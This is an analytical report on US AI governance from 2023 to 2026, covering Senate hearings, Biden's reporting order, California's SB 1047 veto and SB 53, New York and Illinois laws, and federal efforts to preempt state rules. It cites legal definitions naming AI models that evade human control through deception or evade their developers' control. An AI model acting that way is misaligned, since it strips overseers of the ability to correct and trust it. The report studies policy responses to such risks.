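Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, argues that industry witnesses did much to make some policies look impossible. The study covers the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then read the transcripts for recurring ideas about AI, coding passages of one to six lines at a time, and asked which ideas senators picked up. Three stood out:

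- **AI will bring tremendous benefits.** Altman hoped that AI would help cure cancer, and admitted that current systems could not. At the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The qualification had gone.
- **AI is inevitable.** A senior Nvidia scientist, William Dally, told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Blumenthal, discussing experts who wanted a pause, said he did not think it would happen and compared the AI race to a gold rush.
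- **American AI serves American values.** Witnesses contrasted a market-led American approach with a state-led Chinese one, and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

Leach concludes that these ideas pushed present harms aside and made strict regulation look futile or even un-American.

The study is convincing about which ideas dominated the hearings but less so about where senators got them. Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea appeared. The paper also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16, ten of them from industry, in another. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, in May, before Dally used it at the third. Senators also had their own reasons to believe that AI was unstoppable, including rivalry with China.

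The industry did not agree on regulation either. Leach writes that Altman and Blumenthal were unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power, but Altman had asked for an agency that could revoke his company's license. He may have expected Congress never to create it. Either way, the ideas Leach describes were a clearer argument against a pause than against licensing. If AI is inevitable, a pause only lets someone else take the lead, whereas a license lets development continue under supervision.

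### Biden's executive order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) is dated October 30, two days before the British government opened an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 imposed a duty on companies, which none of the official American documents of 2019 to 2022 had done.

Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". He defined this as a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to national security, public health or safety, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team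 tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The Commerce Department was to work out technical criteria for which models counted. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, this was several times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so the threshold was somewhat higher than the pause letter's. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days at full speed.

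This is a limited form of step 3, because companies reported to the government and not to the public. A company that crossed the threshold had to file reports but did not have to halt development. It could still release a model after reporting alarming test results, because Biden gave Commerce no power under this section to refuse permission.

The legal basis for the reporting rule in Biden's order was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. It also lets the government demand information from companies about their capacity to supply what defense requires. Critics thought Biden had stretched the law. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, called important sections of the order a significant overreach, citing the Act's definition of "national defense" and earlier presidents' use of it for tangible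 shortages and production crises. House Republicans took up the complaint in a March 2024 House Oversight Committee hearing, *White House Overreach on AI*. Biden's defenders could answer that asking for information is the mildest use of the Act. That answer works for a reporting rule, but it would not have applied to a licensing requirement.

### Why the debate settled on reporting

Limits on presidential power explain much of the outcome. Biden could order reports by himself, but only an act of Congress could create a licensing agency with money and staff, or a general power to stop training runs. Several senators admitted in May that Congress had not managed to pass even a national privacy law. In the Republican-controlled House, Science Committee chairman Frank Lucas preferred to wait. Lucas (2023), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, told a hearing that October that "rushing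 to regulate" could harm innovation and American leadership.

Supporters of licensing also disagreed about what to license. Altman wanted to cover a handful of future models, while Marcus wanted to cover anything that reached 100 million people. Senator Mazie Hirono could not envision a licensing scheme for something so vast. Reporting could be required before those disputes were settled. It could also help settle them, because officials who receive test results can better judge which models need more than a report. All three witnesses at the May hearing had accepted transparency as a starting point, including Montgomery, who did not want an agency.

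The dates make it doubtful that the pause letter's radical demand helped the case for compulsory reporting by making it look moderate. British ministers floated compulsory reporting for models above a compute threshold in the white paper of March 29, which they must have drafted before the letter made news. Jean-Pierre said the next day that the White House's own process was already underway. The letter and the extinction statement more plausibly helped by drawing attention to the subject, though ChatGPT probably did more. Hawley remarked in May that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, before the technology had "burst into public consciousness".

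The campaigners had adjusted their demands. On October 25 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI, published a joint letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which asked for three specific American policies. Five days later Biden signed an executive order that required reports but not licenses. Because it was not a statute, his successor could cancel it with another order, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

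## California's vetoed safety bill and the state laws that followed

A state law would be harder to remove than Biden's executive order. California was the obvious place to write one because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have their headquarters there. On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. The legislature passed a heavily amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, and New York and Illinois then adopted laws that copied much of its wording.

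### What SB 1047 demanded

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and more than $100 million of computing. By outside estimates, no company had yet released a model that large. Anyone who spent over $10 million adapting such a model, using at least 3×10^25 operations, would also have had to comply. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

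Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered the same scale of loss from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Before starting to train a model, a developer would have had to

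- protect it against theft, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control;
- write a safety plan that set out its tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and follow it.

The bill would have required developers to test whether a covered model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train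 a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop. A judge could compare a developer's safety plan with those of its competitors when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

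SB 1047 is a weak form of step 4 on the scale of positions, mandatory testing with power to block a model. Developers would have judged their own models, and the state could have gone to court if it disagreed. No official would have tested or approved a model before release, whereas Sam Altman's licensing plan would have given that job to an agency.

### Amendments, lobbying and votes

Legislators amended the bill at least nine times between March and late August, going by the versions in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and the dates on the April draft. The basic design hardly changed. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, already describes duties on developers and computing providers, a state oversight body, and a public computing cluster. The amendments mostly narrowed who the bill covered and weakened its penalties.

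In June Wiener added the $100 million floor and dropped wording that would have covered a cheaper model if people expected it to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. He also limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. That mattered to companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights, because nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. In August he made five larger concessions:

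- **Perjury.** Developers would no longer certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which removed the only threat of criminal punishment for a false certificate.
- **A new regulator.** He gave up the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, and left a nine-member board inside an existing agency.
- **The legal standard.** "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe became "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases.
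- **Penalties before harm.** The attorney general lost the power to seek civil penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent.
- **Small adapters.** Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model fell outside the bill.

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should handle the safety of frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier, yet his company now opposed a bill that did not require licenses. These positions are consistent if OpenAI wanted only federal rules, but they also fit the suspicion that the company found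 licensing easier to support when nobody was about to enact it.

Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator also opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred employees of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), is therefore only roughly right. Silicon Valley was divided, although most of the industry's money and its largest firms were against the bill.

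The Senate first passed the bill in May, 32 to 1, according to California Compute's *SB 1047 veto*. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Senate's no votes rose from one to nine while Wiener was weakening the bill. His concessions probably kept Democrats' support, but they did not calm the opposition, because lobbying had intensified over the summer.

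### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

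The text of SB 1047 supports the point about small models. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill would still have covered only models that cost more than $100 million. As training gets cheaper, more capable models would fall below that amount. The complaint about where models are used is weaker. It makes sense for harms like a biased loan decision, where the use creates the danger, and British ministers had relied on the same argument in 2023. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability whether its owner sells it as a medical tool or a shopping assistant.

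Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and did not defend light-touch regulation. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He wanted any such law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. In a statement from CalChamber (2024), Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The bill's supporters, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development everywhere but promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

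### The expert report and SB 53

With the veto, Newsom announced a panel to give the legislature the evidence he said was missing. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill but recommended public disclosure of safety practices, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and assessment by outside experts. It also treated the amount of computation as a reasonable first filter for choosing which models to regulate, preferably combined with other measures, and so only partly agreed with the main objection in Newsom's veto message.

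Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the version that passed the Senate in May was mostly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In the Assembly, after the report came out, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's backers. The first two had also campaigned for SB 1047. The preamble of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) praises the panel's "sound principles" and cites its report as evidence that advances in AI could pose catastrophic risks. Newsom had commissioned the report, so Wiener was relying on a source that the governor could hardly dismiss.

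The new law is much shorter on obligations than the one Newsom had vetoed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Written before training; redacted copy published | Published, and the developer must follow it |
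| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; the developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who work on the risks | Employees whose job is to manage safety risks |
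| Owners of computing clusters | Must check large customers | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 53 dropped both SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline and its broad definition of an incident. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly raised the risk of disaster, while SB 53 requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. SB 53's maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual sales for a company just over the revenue threshold.

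SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer. The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety plan. But because the developer writes the plan, and can change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, SB 53 is at step 3, duties to disclose.

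An earlier draft of SB 53 included audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed them before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. The Assembly passed it with 59 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin called SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

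### New York and Illinois

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* has no audit requirement or shutdown duty, but it would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and smaller models trained on a frontier model's output at a cost above $5 million. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. New York's attorney general would not have had to wait for harm or an imminent threat before seeking them.

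New York Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She then made a deal with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. Hochul signed the version passed in June on December 19, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Legislators agreed to rewrite it in the new year. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the cuts to pressure from the technology industry.

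The rewritten law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the June text and adopts California's definitions and its $500 million revenue threshold. It drops the ban on deploying dangerous models and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Bores kept some provisions that are stronger than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, describe their safety plans "in detail", and register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which they fund. The office can also write rules, so officials could tighten the law later without a legislative vote. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026), Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

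Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue as New York's law, with the same 72-hour deadline and fines of $1 million and $3 million. It goes further by requiring the outside audit that California had dropped. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees the unredacted safety documents and reports any material departures from the law, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Registration and whistleblower protection start on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG.

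The Illinois audit is narrower than the one in SB 1047. California's auditor would have checked whether a developer had met a legal duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has published what it must and followed its own plan, so a company with a lax plan could pass. This may be why OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported the Illinois bill alongside Anthropic (according to the news aggregator Particle News, *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*), though trade groups still objected.

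Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported. Developers are unlikely to run a separate safety program for the rest of the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Illinois politicians disagreed about this approach. In February, Democratic senator Bill Cunningham had introduced the similarly named *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety plan and a transparency report.

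### Whether the vetoed bill helped

Wiener's supporters can argue that the veto of SB 1047 made SB 53 possible, because requiring companies to publish safety plans looked modest next to banning the release of dangerous models. Skeptics can answer that SB 53 passed only because Wiener had dropped every provision the companies seriously opposed.

Much of the evidence supports the skeptics. Disclosure was already respectable without a stronger bill. The witnesses at the Senate hearing of May 2023 had accepted it, Biden had ordered a version of it, and by 2025 the leading companies were publishing safety plans voluntarily, as the preamble of SB 53 notes. The state Senate was about as willing to pass the strong bill (30 to 9) as the weak one (29 to 8), although the weak one gained eleven votes in the Assembly. The decisive change was that Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the stronger bill, and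 the reasons in his veto message don't explain this well. He had objected that the stronger bill picked out models by computing power, ignored how people use them and left out small developers, but SB 53 does the same. Its preamble even states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need another law. SB 53 dropped the release ban, the audits and the large penalties. Hochul's intervention in New York also removed the release ban and the large penalties.

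SB 1047 probably still helped, mainly by forcing Newsom to take a position rather than through contrast with later bills. He said publicly that California had to act and appointed the panel whose report SB 53 later relied on. Once he signed SB 53, legislators in New York and Illinois had a text to copy from the country's largest technology state. Both states went further than SB 53, which would be unlikely if the companies had simply won. New York shortened the deadlines and raised the fines for repeat violations, and Illinois brought back a form of audit with almost no votes against it.

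Better evidence could separate the two explanations. The most useful would be records of what Google, Meta and OpenAI told legislators about a disclosure-only law before SB 1047 existed. If the companies opposed such a law in 2023 but accepted one in 2025, SB 1047 may have changed their position, whereas if they would have accepted one all along, SB 1047 was unnecessary. Roll calls would also identify members who voted against SB 1047 and for SB 53, and researchers could ask them whether the comparison influenced their votes. Researchers could also describe SB 53 to state legislators, telling half of them about SB 1047 first, and compare support. A radical flank effect would produce higher support in the half told about SB 1047, though the experiments by Simpson and colleagues found no such effect from radical demands alone.

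States that never debated a release ban are a weaker test, because they can copy California's text and so are not independent of California. A governor signing a release ban like the one Hochul removed would be more informative, because it would show that the stronger position had become politically safe. None of the three state laws signed by July 2026 contains such a ban.

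## The United States turns against AI regulation in 2025

While California, New York and Illinois were placing new duties on AI developers, the federal government was removing the few it had. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order when he returned to office in January 2025, and over the following year Republicans tried twice to override state AI laws. The first attempt failed in Congress when the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. Trump made the second by executive order in December 2025. Both attempts fit step 1 on the scale of positions, which is to make no new rules and override those of others.

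### The repeal and the reasons for it

On January 23, Trump replaced Biden's order with one directing agencies to put innovation and competitiveness first and to reduce the burden of regulation, according to the law firm BakerHostetler's Mondaq article *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The order led to America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July. The plan required agencies to streamline rules that affect AI, review existing guidance and help build AI infrastructure. Federal policy was back at about step 2, voluntary guidance, where Trump had left it in his first term.

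Officials and companies both cited competition with China as a reason for opposing AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that OpenAI warned the administration of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and that Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global contest. Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

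Trump's second reason was growth. He claimed that his changes had already brought trillions of dollars of investment. But investors were already spending heavily while Biden's order was in force, and worldwide funding for AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

He also argued that fifty sets of state rules were hardest on start-ups. A large firm can afford lawyers for every state, so complicated rules may protect it from smaller rivals. This objection is weak for laws like California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to the largest developers, but stronger for Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which placed duties on developers and on the businesses that use their systems.

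When the administration invited comments on the Action Plan, several large companies asked for relief from state law. OpenAI wanted Congress to replace state rules with a "purely voluntary" national framework, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Google wanted a single national framework for frontier models, focused on national security. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also asked for preemption, while Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it.

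### How executives' statements changed

Two years before OpenAI made that request, Sam Altman asked senators for an agency that could license powerful models. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for a wider change in how technology leaders write. The study began with 19 people: top executives of leading AI companies and the chip maker Nvidia, partners of investment firms that backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Pérez-Urbina kept the seven who wrote most on the subject and chose two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025.

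The study measured faith in technology, not opinions on regulation. Pérez-Urbina coded the texts sentence by sentence. Sentences that promised a near-utopian future, called technology the engine of progress or dismissed a concern added to a text's "pro" total. Sentences that admitted a risk, or proposed a remedy other than more technology, added to its "anti" total. Some kinds of sentence counted double, and Pérez-Urbina adjusted the totals for length. Two scores came out of this:

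- Adherence = pro − anti
- Balance = the smaller total ÷ (pro + anti)

A text with 10 points for and 5 against would score 5 on adherence and 0.33 on balance. A balance of 0 means a text is entirely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

Five of the seven authors scored higher on adherence in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Google's Sundar Pichai went from slightly skeptical in a 2020 article on why AI needs regulation to strongly enthusiastic in 2025. But the authors also moved further apart. The highest and lowest scores both date from after ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman became more cautious.

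Two texts per person are too few to show a trend, and Pérez-Urbina warns that the executives may simply have been writing for different audiences. But Altman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla published some of the most enthusiastic texts in 2023 and 2024, while Biden was president. Trump's election therefore did not start the change in tone, although it gave enthusiasts a government that agreed with them.

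### A ten-year ban enters the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium on AI rules in May 2024. He called it a "learning period" and modeled it on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. His proposal would have limited new federal mandates as well as state ones. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in early May 2025. Altman, a witness, was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but said that one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded great to him.

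Days later Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a moratorium into the budget bill. The text, quoted in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025), would bar state and local governments for ten years from enforcing their own rules, existing or future, on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The consumer group Public Citizen later counted more than 200 state laws that the provision would probably override.

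Guthrie put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills, so Guthrie placed the moratorium in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI. At the committee's meeting on May 14, California Republican Jay Obernolte argued that the money needed protection from state rules, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington.

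Obernolte, who had said in February that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing", was now defending a bill that did so. He told the committee that nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years and that Congress had to write a national law. Democrats answered that Congress had failed for years to regulate social media or privacy. The committee approved the provision 29 to 24. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Republicans talked to consumer protection groups and then exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties before the full House voted. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025).

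On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. She threatened to oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the provision still in it. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so party leaders had to take her threat seriously.

### The Senate softens the ban, then strikes it

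To satisfy the Byrd Rule, Cruz turned the ban into a condition for federal money. Under his text of June 5, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the condition, which surprised lobbyists on both sides. She then reopened the question. Cruz's revised text made clear that a state would put its share of the existing $42.5 billion broadband program at risk only if it took some of the new money.

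The condition put the most pressure on Republican states, which tend to be rural and have small budgets. Montana's share of the broadband program equaled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and objected that it would stop the states from acting but provide no national policy.

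Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected to the moratorium because she wanted to protect state laws on children's safety online and her state's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying musicians' voices without consent. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt such laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) called the deal worse than the original, and 130 organizations warned in a letter that the wording could still defeat child safety laws.

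The deal lasted about a day. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* gives an hour-by-hour account of Monday, June 30. That morning the conservative lawyer Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's radio and video show to attack what he called "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. Davis says 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. At about eight in the evening Blackburn announced that the wording was unacceptable, and an hour later she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed it, so with Blackburn and the 47 Democrats there were 50 votes for removal. Susan Collins of Maine supplied the 51st.

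After four in the morning on July 1, the Senate voted to strike Cruz's provision. Cruz voted to strike it too, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill, and Trump signed it on July 4.

Bannon and Davis claimed credit for the victory, and a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute agreed with their account. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her. IAPP attributes her reversal to the letter from the 130 organizations and to Cruz's refusal to remove the words about burden. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since the letter gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal and the phone calls made it politically risky for other Republicans to stay.

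### Why it lost by so much

The moratorium came closer to passing than the 99 to 1 vote to strike it suggests. On Monday morning it seemed to have enough votes, and four Republican defections were enough to defeat it. The other 48 Republicans who voted to strike it, including Cruz, did so when the outcome was no longer in doubt. The vote shows that almost no senator wanted to be on record defending the moratorium once it was losing, which is the kind of risk Joseph Lehman's definition of a safe policy is about. The vote doesn't show how many senators disliked the idea. Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, had just announced that he would retire. He also opposed the budget bill as a whole, so his vote may have had little to do with AI.

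Trump could have changed this. Cruz said the president had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement," but Axios (2025) noted that Trump had never said anything specific about the moratorium in public. Davis had urged him and his staff to stay out of it. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both openly supported the moratorium, but neither could protect a senator from angry primary voters. The moratorium was therefore only partly a White House position.

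The industry's support for the moratorium was also less solid than it looked. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large firms, and a group funded by Meta was buying advertisements for it. But an unnamed industry lobbyist told Obsolete that Andreessen Horowitz was behind the push and that bigger companies had feared looking greedy. The lobbyist said they all wanted the moratorium, but many preferred to work through trade associations and other proxies. Some technology companies opposed the moratorium.

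The ban's deeper weakness was that its supporters offered nothing to replace the state laws. Congress has often overridden the states, as it did for trucking in 1994, but usually by writing a national rule. Senators who backed the ban would have had to explain to parents and musicians why they should lose an existing protection while Congress considered a replacement. Blackburn argued that the states had acted and Congress had not. Support for states' rights and resentment of big technology companies both gave Republicans reason to oppose the ban. In the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Thierer named hostility to those companies as the deciding factor.

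The 99 senators had agreed that states could make rules, but not that those rules should be strict. Many Republicans who voted to strike the ban still wanted light federal rules, and Guthrie promised to keep working for preemption.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to reach the same end without Congress. His order, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave several officials separate ways to put pressure on the states:

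- The attorney general would form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, for instance as unconstitutional interference with interstate commerce.
- The commerce secretary would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on it would lose access to broadband money not needed for building networks.
- Other agencies would consider withholding grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
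- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes a model change truthful answers.
- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress.

Apparently in response to the Senate's July vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centers or states' own use of AI. That exemption covered only the law they were drafting, so the order did not bar the task force from suing over a state's child safety law.

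An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (Mondaq) that Congress passed statutes to override state rules for airlines and car emissions, whereas Trump was relying on litigation and coordination among agencies. A state law would stay in force unless a court struck it down, so the order's main immediate power was to make legislators worry about lawsuits and lost grants.

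The order achieved little in 2026. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9. In April, Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's discrimination law, the only state law that Trump had named in the order, and the Justice Department joined the suit. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups. It did not reply when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work begun under the order (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The FTC's statement was due in March, but its commissioners did not vote to invite comments on a draft until July 1. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

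Colorado backed down before any court ruled. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notifying people, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is the best evidence that the order worked, but Polis was unusually willing to give way. He is a Democrat who had supported a moratorium in May 2025, though his spokesman said he wanted it to last only two to four years. The lawsuit probably helped him in an argument he was already having within Colorado.

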